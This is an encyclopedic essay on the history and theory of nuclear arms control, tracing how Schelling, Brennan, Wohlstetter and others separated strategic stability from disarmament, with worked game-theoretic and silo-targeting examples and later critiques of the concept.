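# Arms control as mutual hostage-holding: strategic stability in place of disarmament

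## How arms control separated from disarmament, 1945–1961

Arms control is military cooperation between adversaries to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. Disarmament is the reduction of weapons with the goal of abolishing all or nearly all of them. For most of the fifteen years after Hiroshima, governments and their critics used the two terms loosely and treated limited agreements as steps toward a disarmed world. Around 1960, a group of American strategists began to separate the two. Thomas Schelling, an economist at Harvard, his younger colleague Morton Halperin and the mathematician Donald Brennan argued that the way to prevent nuclear war was to make mutual deterrence stable, whether or not that meant fewer weapons. Each population would remain exposed to the other side's retaliation, which Schelling likened to an exchange of hostages. The idea influenced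 American and Soviet negotiators for decades, most visibly in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and critics have complained ever since that it prolonged the danger of nuclear war.

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would hurt the attacker more than the attack would benefit it. Brennan guest-edited *Arms Control* (1960), the special issue of the American academic journal *Daedalus* that brought the new thinking together. He remarked there that deterrence was perhaps older than mankind, since skunks practise it too. Nuclear weapons made a failure of deterrence far deadlier. He cited a hypothetical attack on the United States, analysed for congressional hearings in 1959, in which 263 bombs killed 50 million people.

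A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. A country has a second-strike capability if its forces can survive such an attack and still retaliate. Strategists distinguish counterforce targeting, which aims at the enemy's weapons, from countervalue targeting, which aims at its cities and industry. A first strike is a counterforce attack almost by definition, because the attacker most urgently needs to limit retaliation.

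### Fifteen years of disarmament talks

The first proposals were to abolish atomic weapons. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada asked the United Nations to set up a commission for this purpose, and in June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to it. An international authority would own and manage the world's atomic industry and could punish violators without being blocked by a great-power veto. The United States would destroy its bombs once the system worked. William Frye, a journalist who wrote the history of these talks for Daedalus, thought that, taken at face value, few gestures in history had been so magnanimous. He also explained why Stalin did not see it that way. Most members of the authority would presumably be friendly to Washington. American scientists would still know how to build a bomb, while Soviet scientists could not lawfully acquire that knowledge.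 The United States would also keep its bombs until somebody judged the controls effective, which the Russians professed to believe would never happen.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered within days with a proposal to prohibit atomic weapons by decree. A year later he added periodic inspection, to begin after the United States had destroyed its stockpile. The dispute over what "control" meant faded during the 1950s as Washington adopted the meaning of the Russian word, which is only checking. The two sides were still arguing in 1960 over whether disarmament or control should come first.

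Meanwhile, abolition became impossible to verify. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and by the early 1950s both sides had produced so much fissionable material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, that no inspectorate could trace it all. Jules Moch of France was almost alone in saying so. Even if an audit missed only a modest percentage of a large stockpile, the missing material would be enough to dominate a country that had honestly given up its own weapons. The Soviet Union conceded the point in an official plan of May 1955, and later that year the United States said publicly that it no longer favoured eliminating atomic weapons. Frye concluded that no rational leader could now sign an abolition treaty intending to carry it out.

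Governments still proposed abolition plans because the plans served other purposes, as the negotiations over troop numbers show. In 1952 the Western powers suggested ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million men each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China. The Soviet Union held out for a one-third cut by everyone, which would have preserved its numerical lead. When it suddenly accepted the Western figures in May 1955, the Americans withdrew them that summer, and in March 1956 they proposed 2.5 million instead. The Pentagon had pointed out that anything lower would mean abandoning overseas bases. Frye suspected that the West had proposed numbers it did not want because it counted on a Soviet refusal.

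In September 1959, Nikita Khrushchev proposed "general and complete disarmament" to the UN General Assembly, reviving a Soviet plan of the 1920s. Western diplomats thought the proposal outrageously hypocritical but felt obliged to profess the same goal. At a ten-nation conference in Geneva the following spring, the Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, refused to discuss partial measures unless the West took the blame for abandoning total disarmament, and on 27 June 1960 the Soviet bloc walked out. The two sides also disagreed over terminology. Soviet diplomats had said since the 1920s that Western talk of "arms limitation" masked an inability to disarm, and the Encyclopedia.com entry *Arms Control* attributes the newer phrase "arms control" to a Western search for a more neutral term.

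### From counting weapons to counting survivors

The idea that lasted from the exchanges of 1955 was that inspectors could watch for the preparations a large attack would require, even if hidden bombs were unavoidable. The Soviet plan of that May proposed observers at fixed posts on the ground. President Eisenhower replied in July with "open skies", a scheme for mutual aerial photography. Both proposals left the weapons in place, and Eisenhower later offered to combine them.

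The Soviet Union's launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 made the matter urgent, because a rocket that powerful could also carry a warhead to America. A month later the Gaither Panel, a committee advising Eisenhower, reported that within 12 to 20 years each side would be able to annihilate the other. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume III*, the panel also singled out for urgent study the danger that a government might misjudge whether an attack on it had begun.

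Experts from ten NATO and Warsaw Pact countries met in Geneva in November 1958 to consider how to prevent surprise attack, but they never agreed on what to discuss. The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958), which did the American preparation, expected "discussions (not negotiations)". The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to exclude limits on the size and readiness of forces, arguing that these were disarmament, which was not on the agenda. Minshull told the president's science adviser that the State Department thought the meeting would achieve little without them (*Memorandum From Minshull to Killian*). The Soviet Union took the opposite view to the Chiefs, and a Moscow broadcast of 10 November, preserved in a CIA file, called the study useless unless it was accompanied by steps towards disarmament.

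According to Frye, the conference broke down because the Americans insisted on purely technical talks and the Soviets on purely political ones. He later found these grounds ridiculous and suspected a sounder reason, that comprehensive aerial inspection would have deprived the Soviet Union of the advantage it drew from secrecy. But anyone who prepared seriously for the meeting had to work out which forces an attacker could destroy, with how much warning, and what would be left, questions that disarmament conferences had not usually addressed.

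Albert Wohlstetter, who directed studies of strategic airpower at RAND, a research corporation under contract to the US Air Force, advised the American delegation. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), he attacked the belief that two countries with nuclear weapons deter each other automatically. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that the Russians would be mad to attack even if they had ten thousand missiles and the Americans had only ten obsolete bombers carrying hydrogen bombs. Rovere had assumed that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter supposed that the bombers were on ten separate bases, in shelters strong enough to survive anywhere outside the bomb crater, and estimated that each would still have about one chance in a million of surviving the attack. He concluded that deterrence depends on being able "to strike second" rather than on matching the enemy weapon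 for weapon.

Survival was only one of six hurdles that Wohlstetter listed for a retaliatory force. The force must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get through the defences, and destroy its targets in spite of shelters. Making one hurdle easier to clear often makes another harder. Missile submarines hide well, but an order may not reach them, and their small missiles carry few decoys. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), the revised text that *Foreign Affairs* printed that January, estimated the costs involved in the second hurdle. A single missile costing perhaps $16 million could destroy an unprotected squadron of heavy bombers costing perhaps $500 million over five years. Even after allowing for misses and breakdowns, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one, so buying more unprotected bombers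 was a losing strategy.

By the same reasoning, some additions to the Western arsenal were liabilities. The United States was placing Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, within easy reach of Soviet forces and apparently without blast shelters. Because the missiles were well placed to strike first but would probably not survive to retaliate, Wohlstetter warned that they might provoke a war rather than deter one. He was equally critical of open skies, because a force ready to fire at short notice looks the same from 40,000 feet whether or not its commanders intend to use it.

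His forecast was too pessimistic. He thought that the United States might lack the power to deter an attack at critical moments in the 1960s, but by the autumn of 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had a couple of dozen intercontinental missiles at most. He also supposed that Soviet leaders might find a war tolerable if it cost them considerably fewer than the 20 million dead of the Second World War. His main support for this was that the country had recovered from those losses. But the arms controllers took from him the distinction between the force a country owns and the force it would have left after an attack, and that distinction does not depend on either judgement.

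### The new school

Gerald Holton, the editor of Daedalus, wrote that nobody could have assembled such a collection of papers on arms control even a year earlier. Jerome Wiesner of MIT, who introduced it, thought the literature was thin because there had been little to publish. He did not blame secrecy, since journals and newspapers were full of supposedly secret facts about weapons. Most of the contributors debated their drafts with about forty other specialists in May 1960, and scholars from Harvard and MIT continued the work that summer in a study group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Schelling and Halperin drew the results together in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, writes in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) that Halperin badgered Schelling into the book because no primer covered the whole subject, only essays on parts of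 it.

Brennan defined arms control as a cooperative approach to armament policy, which included the development, deployment and use of weapons as well as their number. It could involve disarmament, or an increase in certain weapons if that made the parties safer, and the cooperation could be "tacit, partial, nebulous, or even grudging". Schelling and Halperin named three aims: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to reduce the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the violence if war comes. In London, the Australian scholar Hedley Bull made a similar distinction in *The Control of the Arms Race* (1961). He defined disarmament as the reduction or abolition of armaments, and arms control as restraint that states exercise in their armaments policies, which may apply to the character, deployment or use of weapons without limiting their quantity.

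The reasoning behind these definitions is clearest in Schelling's *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), a reprint of his essay for the 1960 issue. He observed that advocates of limited agreements nearly always defended them as steps toward ultimate disarmament. A measure against surprise attack was hard to defend this way, because its purpose was to preserve each side's power to retaliate. Schelling proposed judging a measure by its effect on the likelihood of war, and on the scope of a war if one came, rather than by how far it led toward disarmament.

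If weapons are judged by whether they encourage surprise attack, their number is a poor guide. A reconnaissance satellite is welcome if it mainly warns a defender and unwelcome if it mainly finds targets for an attacker. Missile submarines are good for both sides if they are mainly suited to surviving and retaliating, and bad if they are mainly suited to getting close and firing without warning. Schelling even saw an advantage in "dirty" bombs, because fallout can punish an aggressor but acts too slowly to be much help to one who needs to disarm his victim at once. In *The strategy of conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), he applied the test to a ceiling on missile numbers. He noted that concern with surprise attack can reverse the traditional answer that fewer weapons are safer, because a larger force may leave enough surviving missiles to retaliate where a smaller one would not.

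None of this required trust, because both governments had an interest in shrinking the advantage of striking first, which made war more likely for both. Schelling thought that frank distrust was a better basis for an understanding than a pretence of good faith. He made one exception for a Soviet Union that had already decided to attack. Brennan gave several pages to that case, because such a government would sign an agreement only to improve its position for the coming war. He thought the evidence was overwhelmingly against the Soviet Union having made that decision, though he admitted that it was not proof. Soviet leaders were telling their own people that war was not inevitable, and they held no drills to evacuate their largest cities.

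Schelling himself identified serious drawbacks to his approach of judging measures one at a time. Deciding whether a measure is stabilising requires technical analysis that experts will disagree on and the public can hardly follow, and a new invention may change the answer before negotiations end. Narrow measures are also hard to negotiate because a single measure may favour one side so plainly that it obscures the common gain, whereas in a large package the advantages to each side tend to cancel out.

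Partly for such reasons, Schelling put his hopes in unsigned agreements. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated over a treaty, each expecting the others to resume if it did. Schelling called this a genuine instance of arms control. His other examples were the lines that patrolling bombers did not cross, the absence of jamming of each other's military communications, and the care both powers would probably take to keep American and Soviet troops from fighting each other directly. In each case, one side acts or holds back only as long as the other does the same.

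The line therefore has to be simple enough for both sides to find without discussion, so a halt to all tests is likely to last longer than a halt to tests above a certain yield. The motive also has to be clear to the other side. If the United States moved its missiles to submarines in order to look less threatening, the move would reassure Soviet planners only if they could see why it had been worth the money. Schelling wrote that it was an unanswered question whether the Russians were disposed to cooperate in this way at all. The evidence from the moratorium was mixed. It held for almost three years without a treaty, but on 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing in the atmosphere, and the United States resumed its own tests within weeks.

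### Dissent, and the two vocabularies of 1961

The contributors to Daedalus held differing views. Brennan found comprehensive programmes more attractive than limited ones and doubted only that anyone could negotiate them. He also noted that many students of the subject used the term "arms control" only for explicit agreements. The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm was furthest from Schelling and argued for unilateral disarmament.

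Fromm argued that deterrence ruins a society whether it fails or succeeds. If it fails, the survivors of a thermonuclear war will not be people who cherish freedom. If it succeeds, life under a permanent threat of destruction breeds fear, callousness and indifference to the values the weapons are meant to defend. He thought mutual fear was the main thing that could drive either power to war, so if one disarmed, the chief cause of war would disappear. He also shared the conviction of pacifists who refused to help make civilians hostages for their governments' conduct. Schelling had used the same hostage comparison in the same issue to describe how peace might hold.

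The argument depends heavily on Fromm's reading of the Soviet Union as a conservative, class-ridden state that no longer sought world revolution. If he was wrong, a disarmed America would have had no chance to correct the mistake. He conceded that neither government would accept total unilateral disarmament in the near future, and in practice he recommended more modest measures. Following the psychologist Charles Osgood, he wanted the United States to take a series of unilateral steps, such as stopping tests or evacuating a base. It would announce each step in advance and hope for a response, but would not make the step conditional on one.

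This comes close to Schelling's tacit bargaining, and Brennan deliberately framed his definition to include it. But Osgood wanted each step to put the side taking it at a clear but not crippling military disadvantage, while for Schelling a good step might be an expensive programme of better-protected missiles, which gives up no retaliatory power and still leaves the other side with less reason to fear a sudden attack.

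Outside this circle, the older link between arms control and disarmament persisted. In May 1961 Gene Lyons, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, described arms control as a middle road between unstable deterrence and general disarmament, which he considered hopeless. Lyons (1961), in *Arms Control in a Cold War*, nevertheless wanted it both to stabilise deterrence and to provide a first step toward general disarmament. He saw that its goals could conflict. A test ban would discourage other countries from building nuclear weapons, but it would also stop American work on the small warheads needed for retaliatory forces that were harder to destroy.

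Governments also continued to use the language of both arms control and disarmament. On 20 September 1961 John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, and Zorin, the Soviet delegate in the previous year's walkout, issued a joint statement of principles for negotiating general and complete disarmament. States would keep only the non-nuclear forces they needed for internal order and for contributions to a United Nations peace force, and would disarm in stages under strict international control. The two men could not agree whether inspectors could check the weapons a country still had or only the destruction of those it gave up, so they left that question out of the statement.

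Six days later Kennedy signed the law that created the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The statute gave "arms control" and "disarmament" a single definition, which covered everything from inspection and limitation to the elimination of armaments of all kinds. The definition included only measures under international agreement, so it excluded the unsigned restraints that Schelling had valued so highly.

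## Strategic stability: how the incentive to strike first is measured

Schelling proposed judging weapons by their effect on the likelihood of war. Doing so requires estimating how much a government would gain, or think it would gain, by attacking first. The strategists of 1960 simply called a situation "stable" when neither side had much to gain by striking first. More specific terms came later, and their meanings have never settled. *Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson 2013) collects ten essays on the subject, and in the foreword Schelling wonders how many meanings there are.

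James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gives the volume's most exact definitions in his chapter, *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (2013). He calls a crisis stable if neither side has, or believes it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to do so. Arms race stability exists if neither side has, or believes it has, a reason to enlarge or improve its forces out of fear that an opponent would gain a meaningful advantage by using nuclear weapons first in a future crisis. Both definitions depend on motive, so if a government fires a nuclear weapon because it is losing a conventional war, crisis instability is not the cause.

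Acton treats the two conditions as one phenomenon on different timescales. A government that fears for its forces can fire them within minutes, put them on alert within hours, move them within months or build more over several years. China's defence minister, Lin Biao, ordered a nuclear alert in October 1969 because he thought a Soviet attack was imminent. Early in 1962, Khrushchev learned that the Americans had examined a first-strike plan during the previous summer's Berlin crisis, and this seems to be part of why he sent missiles to Cuba. Acton therefore calls a relationship strategically stable if neither side has a reason to change its force posture out of fear that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis.

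Others use "strategic stability" more loosely. Edward Warner, who represented the US Secretary of Defense in the talks on the 2010 New START treaty, distinguished three uses. In the narrowest, states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first, for any reason, or to build up their nuclear forces. A wider use means that nuclear-armed states are not fighting each other, and the widest means peaceful relations across a region or the world. Acton counted 49 appearances of "stable", "stability" and "instability" in the main text of the 2010 review of American nuclear policy, which defines none of them. Russian officials extend the term to imbalances in conventional forces, and many Chinese scholars doubt that it fits two powers as unequal as China and the United States.

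In 1990, Washington and Moscow agreed on a definition. According to Trenin's summary in *Strategic Stability in the Changing World* (2019), they would call a situation strategically stable if no country had a reason to be the first to attack with nuclear weapons. Alexei Arbatov, a Russian specialist on arms control, observed 28 years later that they had agreed on no other definition, and he thought their understandings of the term by then had virtually nothing in common. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) uses Warner's narrowest sense as its baseline for comparing national interpretations. In Texas National Security Review's *Understanding Schelling's Nuclear Paradigms with Francis J. Gavin* (2026), the historian Francis Gavin complained that people still use the term without defining it. A practical merit of Acton's narrow sense is that some of it can be calculated.

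### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Two governments may both prefer peace and still end up at war, because each fears that the other will attack and knows that the other has the same fear. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether this could happen to two rational players who fully understood their situation, and a small example shows that it could.

Suppose two governments in a crisis must each choose whether to wait or strike, without knowing what the other will choose. The table gives the value one government places on each outcome. The other government faces the same numbers.

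| | The other side waits | The other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 10 | −100 |
| **Strike** | 0 | −80 |

Peace is the best outcome for both sides. But if the other side is going to strike anyway, a government loses 20 points less by striking than by waiting, because its attack destroys some of the weapons that would otherwise hit it. If the other side strikes with probability *p*, waiting is worth an average of 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*, and striking is worth −80*p*. Waiting is better only while *p* is below 1/3.

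There are two stable outcomes: both sides wait if each is confident that the other will wait, and both strike if each is convinced that the other will strike. Game theorists call this an assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, attacking would be the better choice whatever the other side did. War can start in an assurance game even if neither side is greedy or aggressive. A faulty radar that raises one government's estimate of the chance that the other will strike from 20 to 40 per cent is enough to make attack the better choice.

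Now suppose both sides put their missiles where most would survive an attack, so that being struck while waiting costs 85 instead of 100. The advantage of going first shrinks from 20 points to 5, and waiting is better until *p* reaches 2/3. Each side also knows that the other is now less likely to panic, so it has less to fear. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, used this reasoning when senators asked him why he was pleased that the Soviet Union was protecting its missiles. According to Schelling's foreword, he answered that the Soviets could not consider attacking unless they thought they were vulnerable to an American first strike.

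The example understates the effect because it leaves the value of striking alone at zero. If the victim's forces survive and their retaliation would lower that value by 60, waiting is better until the chance of being attacked exceeds 14 in 15. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for any government. But the example separates three factors in the decision: how much a side gains by going first if there is a war, how much better peace is than a successful surprise attack, and how likely the other side is to strike.

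Schelling was especially interested in how that likelihood compounds through what he called a "multiplier" effect. In a simple version, each side has a 5 per cent chance of attacking for reasons of its own, and adds half of whatever chance it sees of an attack by the other. Each side's probability rises from 5 per cent to 7.5, then 8.75, and eventually settles at 10. If each adds four-fifths of the other's probability, they settle at 25. If each adds all of it, the probabilities keep rising until war is certain.

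The word "multiplier" came from Keynesian economics, where it describes how a rise in spending raises national income by more than the original sum, because one person's spending is another's income. The historian Benjamin Wilson emphasized this connection in *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (2019), whereas strategists and historians had long assumed that stability was inherent in the logic of rational deterrence. Wilson pointed out that Schelling, though known as a game theorist, had trained as a Keynesian modeller in the late 1940s and had written a textbook on the algebra of national income. Halfway through the 1958 paper, Schelling put aside the game and turned to a model in which each side's probability of attack adjusts to the other's. Whether a disturbance dies away in such a model depends on how strongly each side reacts, as in a model of income and spending. The cybernetics of the period, which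 studied feedback in machines and living things, dealt with similar self-correcting systems.

Schelling's model had little to do with actual weapons. It did not distinguish between first and second strikes, or between attacks on cities and attacks on missiles, and it led him to recommend that both sides get rid of their warning systems because they produce false alarms. His colleagues at RAND thought the opposite. Wohlstetter supplied the detail about bases and bombers. In Wilson's account, the other strategists adopted "stability" largely to justify deployments they already favoured, an accusation Wilson later developed in a book.

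Schelling gave a simpler account in 2013. He wrote that the term came from elementary physics, in which a stable equilibrium recovers after a disturbance, and that Wohlstetter's article had been the decisive document. The two accounts are compatible, since economists had borrowed the same idea from physics. Wilson also found that physicists who wrote about nuclear strategy could use the word very differently. In 1956 C. W. Sherwin described a "truly stable state" as one in which a country's own cities and weapons were safe while its adversary's were exposed. Wilson's history does not show whether the concept is sound, but it does explain why a term that sounds quantitative was introduced without any measurement of how strongly governments react to one another's fears.

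### What a first strike would leave

Analysts could at least estimate the advantage of striking first, and during the Cold War they put great effort into modelling nuclear exchanges. Suppose each side has 100 single-warhead missiles in underground silos, and a warhead aimed at a silo has an 80% chance of destroying it. An attacker who fires all his missiles destroys about 80 of the other side's, leaving it with 20 while he has none. If he cares about the balance of forces, he has made his own position worse.

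If each missile instead carries ten warheads that can go to separate targets, the attacker can aim two warheads at every silo by firing only 20 missiles. A silo survives both with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, so about four enemy missiles remain, while the attacker still has 80. The attacker has used 200 warheads to destroy 960, because each missile destroyed in its silo carried ten.

Engineers call such warheads MIRVs, for multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles. They make a missile both a more powerful weapon and a more valuable target. As a rough rule, the first warhead aimed at each silo gives the attacker a net gain in warheads if its chance of success multiplied by the number of warheads in the silo is greater than one. The product can never exceed one when each silo holds a single warhead, but in this example it is eight when each holds ten.

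The total number of weapons is therefore a poor measure of stability. If each side had 1,000 single-warhead missiles, an attacker who fired all of them would leave the enemy with 200 and keep none. If each side instead put the same 1,000 warheads on 100 missiles, an attacker could leave the enemy with about 40 warheads and keep 800. Equal cuts do not necessarily improve stability either. If both sides halved their forces of ten-warhead missiles, an attacker could use ten missiles to reduce the victim's 50 to about two.

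Schelling used similar arithmetic to warn about ceilings on missile numbers. He supposed that a country needed 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack and that each attacking missile had an even chance of destroying its target. To leave fewer than 100, an attacker would need just over 200 missiles against a force of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800. The argument depends on each missile carrying only one warhead. If each carried ten, an attacker who also had 800 missiles could deliver the 2,400 warheads with 240 of them and hold back the other 560, so even a force of 800 would be vulnerable to a first strike.

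Equal reductions also have unequal effects when the two forces differ in composition. Rothenberg (1967), in *Strategy, Arms Control, and the Deployment of Defensive Weapons Systems*, considered an American proposal to cut all strategic weapons by 30 per cent. The United States would have lost more long-range missiles, and the Soviet Union more of the medium-range missiles aimed at Europe. Rothenberg expected little change in the threat to Europe because the Soviet advantage there was so large, but thought the cut might reduce America's options for attacking Soviet weapons in a war. He expected a clearer gain in stability from a plan to retire unprotected ("soft") missiles and bombers, because these were the unstable part of both arsenals.

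According to *Arms Races and War Initiation*, a critical study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, the economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito went further and built a formal model in which some arms races lead to peace and some disarming races lead to war. The study attributes these results to questionable assumptions about when a government would attack and what a nuclear war would be like. The silo example calls for the same caution, because it gives averages and assumes that each warhead succeeds or fails independently. On that assumption, the chance that no enemy missile survives the two-warhead attack is only about one in 60. A flaw common to all the attacker's guidance systems could ruin the plan, and no government can rehearse the attack. Schelling saw some safety in this uncertainty and suggested that a ban on large tests might preserve it by preventing either side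 from learning how its weapons would perform against buried missiles.

The victim might also launch its missiles before the warheads arrived. Acton reports that Soviet war planning in the 1960s depended entirely on attacking before the Americans did, and that planners added options for launching on warning and for delayed retaliation only from the early 1970s. Launching on warning removes the attacker's advantage, but it allows a false alarm to start a war.

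The appeal of a result such as 80 missiles against four depends on what a leader thinks nuclear weapons are for. Those four missiles could still destroy up to 40 cities. Robert Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), argued that leaders have a negligible incentive to strike first if they expect any all-out war to end in mutual devastation, but may have a considerable one if they judge the result by counting surviving warheads. He thought vulnerable command posts and communications added even more to this temptation than multiple warheads did, because destroying these systems might prevent the victim from using its surviving weapons.

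Governments eventually took up the point about warheads. The 1990 declaration, as Arbatov quotes it, called for "reducing the concentration of warheads" on missiles and prioritizing highly survivable systems. Arbatov complained that Russia's new Sarmat, a heavy land-based missile, conflicted with both principles. The 2010 American review proposed leaving one warhead on each land-based missile to reduce the incentive to strike first.

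### How a verdict can reverse

The case for missile submarines depended on the technology of 1960. Their crews could wait out an ambiguous warning, and Schelling noted that their warheads were smaller and perhaps less accurate than those of land-based missiles, so they threatened cities more than the other side's retaliatory force. Submarine missiles accurate enough to destroy silos would threaten that force as well, and a cheap way to track submarines would leave them open to attack.

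A few years before 1960, many people expected missiles in underground sites to be simple, sturdy and hard to destroy. By 1960, many feared that greater accuracy and explosive power had made these missiles better suited to a first strike. Schelling warned that the obvious response, a treaty restricting accurate guidance, could end up prohibiting the remedy. He thought accurate guidance might turn out to be the main hope for mobile missiles, which would be safer because an attacker would not know where to aim.

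Mobile missiles also change the case for reconnaissance satellites. Another photograph tells an attacker little more about fixed silos, but frequent photographs could reveal the position of missiles that travel by rail. Schelling suggested that the two sides might agree to give up some kinds of surveillance so that each could keep its railways unobserved. The proposal follows directly from his test, though it was odd in a decade when American diplomats constantly pressed for more inspection.

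The effect of civil defence (shelters and plans to evacuate cities) on stability depends on who has time to use it. Suppose that shelters reduce every loss in the two-player example by 20, so that each side loses 60 in a mutual attack and a side struck while waiting loses 80. The advantage of going first and the threshold of 1/3 are unchanged. But a government that plans an attack can fill its shelters beforehand, while its victim has no time to do so. If the shelters cut the attacker's loss to 40 and the victim's only to 90, the advantage of going first rises to 50 points, and waiting is better only while the chance of being attacked is below 1/6. Missile defence raises the same difficulty.

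Schelling thought an instinct of this kind might partly explain the US government's strong aversion to civil defence. Officials probably feared that a genuine programme would start a new branch of the arms race. He did not defend their aversion, and he wondered how much civil defence the Soviet Union was carrying out in private and why it kept quiet about it. The arithmetic is compatible with either policy, since shelters that work equally well with or without warning would save lives without rewarding an attacker.

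New weapons have continued to change the incentive to strike first. When the theory began, a state could plausibly limit a nuclear attack only by using its own nuclear weapons to destroy the enemy's before launch. Acton pointed out in 2013 that America's potential adversaries now also feared precise conventional missiles, which might destroy so much of their nuclear force before launch that missile defences could stop the rest. A definition of stability that covers only nuclear arsenals would leave out this danger, which exists even if the fear is technically mistaken, because a government acts on the threat it perceives.

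### Weapons or politics

These calculations all assume a crisis in which two governments already fear each other. In 1960 Schelling called military technology "a main determinant" of the likelihood of war and wrote that both powers were trapped by it. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, objected almost at once. In *On Escalation and Deterrence* (1961), he accepted that weapons fit only for a first strike were dangerous, but thought that neither side was likely to launch a deliberate nuclear attack in the next ten years, even with the vulnerable forces of the time, because any rational leader would fear the victim's surviving weapons.

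Pool expected the danger to come from smaller wars. He argued that a war tends to grow until the losing side could only worsen its position by escalating. A country with strong nuclear forces but weak conventional ones may lose a smaller war and be tempted to escalate. Stability therefore required adequate forces at every level as well as missiles that could survive an attack. This is a serious gap in the two-player example, which offers only peace or all-out attack. Acton later criticized the Cold War models on related grounds. He thought a frightened government would be much more likely to use a few nuclear weapons to scare its opponent into backing down than to attempt a full disarming strike.

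Jervis, who expanded his essay for Political Science Quarterly in 1993, wrote that states start wars for political objectives. He found it hard to name even one war that both sides would have wanted to undo as soon as it began. The arms controllers had never worried that British forces were vulnerable to an American attack. They took American-Soviet hostility for granted and examined the weapons, so they may have exaggerated both the danger of crisis instability and the good that technical agreements could do.

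His most precise objection is that the standard analysis measures the gap between striking first and striking second but leaves out the value of peace. A government that expects to do well if peace lasts may hold back even when that gap is large, while one that expects its position to worsen may attack even when the gap is small. In the example, if the losses stay at their original values but the value of peace rises from 10 to 40, the threshold rises from 1/3 to 2/3, the same increase as when the missiles became survivable. If the value of peace falls to 2, a government should strike once it sees more than a 9 per cent chance of attack.

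If a government values peace less than a successful surprise attack, say at −5 against zero, it should strike however peaceful the other side is, and narrowing the gap between first and second strikes makes no difference. It would still hold back if it expected heavy retaliation. If striking alone is worth −60, as in the earlier example, the government should wait unless the chance of being attacked exceeds 11 in 12. Survivable forces therefore calm a government that fears attack. They also deter one that is tempted to attack for reasons of its own, an effect that does not depend on the theory of accidental war.

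The two theories of war can nevertheless call for opposite policies. One says that threats frighten an adversary and bring on the war they are meant to prevent, as in a common reading of 1914. The other says that wars start when an aggressor meets too little resistance, as in 1939. Jervis noted that neither case fits its theory neatly. If the main danger is aggression, a country may want its adversary's missiles to be vulnerable, because that makes its own threats more credible. Progress in arms control around 1990 also fitted the political explanation better than the technical one. Enormous obstacles under Brezhnev vanished once Gorbachev began to change the Soviet Union from within.

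Wohlstetter came to distrust the doctrine that others had built on his work. In 1988 he and Stephen Prowse rejected strategic stability because, they argued, it assumed that countries go to war mainly because each misunderstands the other's intention to attack. Acton replied that its advocates had never claimed this, only that if relations broke down for some other reason, it would be better if nobody felt pressed to fire first. That is a fair defence, though it gives up much of what Schelling had said about technology in 1960. Jervis conceded that when a war would do both sides so much harm, he could not easily see how one would start unless at least one government thought it inevitable and preferred to strike first.

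Jervis also saw a limit to how much stability anyone should want. The political scientist Glenn Snyder had described a paradox in which two countries that feel safe from all-out nuclear war may feel freer to fight smaller wars. Jervis thought the risk of losing control restrained them. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, a local Soviet officer shot down an American reconnaissance plane against Moscow's wishes, which helped convince Kennedy that the confrontation had become too dangerous to continue. If leaders believed that such accidents could never lead to nuclear war, they would take more risks in a crisis and have less reason to avoid one. Jervis doubted that arms control could ever make them feel that safe.

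## The mutual hostage relationship and assured destruction

Missiles that survive a first strike deter an attacker only if they threaten something he cannot bear to lose. For the two superpowers, that was above all their own people. In his 1960 essay, Schelling wrote that a standoff between two retaliatory forces is "in some ways equivalent to an exchange of hostages". Weapons that can kill civilians but cannot destroy missiles therefore "acquire virtue", because they can punish an attack without giving either side much reason to strike first.

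Schelling's precedent was the practice of ancient despots who hated and distrusted one another. They exchanged hostages, drank wine from the same glass, met in public so that neither could massacre the other, and even exchanged spies so that authentic information would get through. A ruler might trade a son for a daughter purely to enforce a contract, and perhaps a little affection would develop in later generations. Schelling suspected that such rulers understood better than modern governments how to calm relations with an enemy. He gave the comparison only a few sentences, and it fits the nuclear case better in some respects than in others.

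### The terms of a hostage bargain

A ruler who hands over a hostage makes his promise believable if four conditions hold. He must value the hostage. The holder must be able and willing to harm the hostage if the ruler breaks his promise. It must be impossible to rescue the hostage. The hostage must also be safe as long as the ruler keeps his promise, because otherwise the ruler gains nothing by keeping it.

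Soviet and American leaders valued their populations, but nobody knew how large a loss would deter them. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that any real political leader would see one hydrogen bomb on one city as the result of a catastrophic blunder. That year Harold Brown, a former secretary of the air force, wrote that Soviet leaders might accept heavy losses if they expected the United States to cease to exist and their own country to recover. Boylan, Brennan and Kahn (1972) quoted both men in *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"*, a report for the Pentagon, and sided with Brown. Bundy's view implied that a few surviving submarines were enough for deterrence, while Brown's implied that deterrence also depended on which country would come out of a war in better shape.

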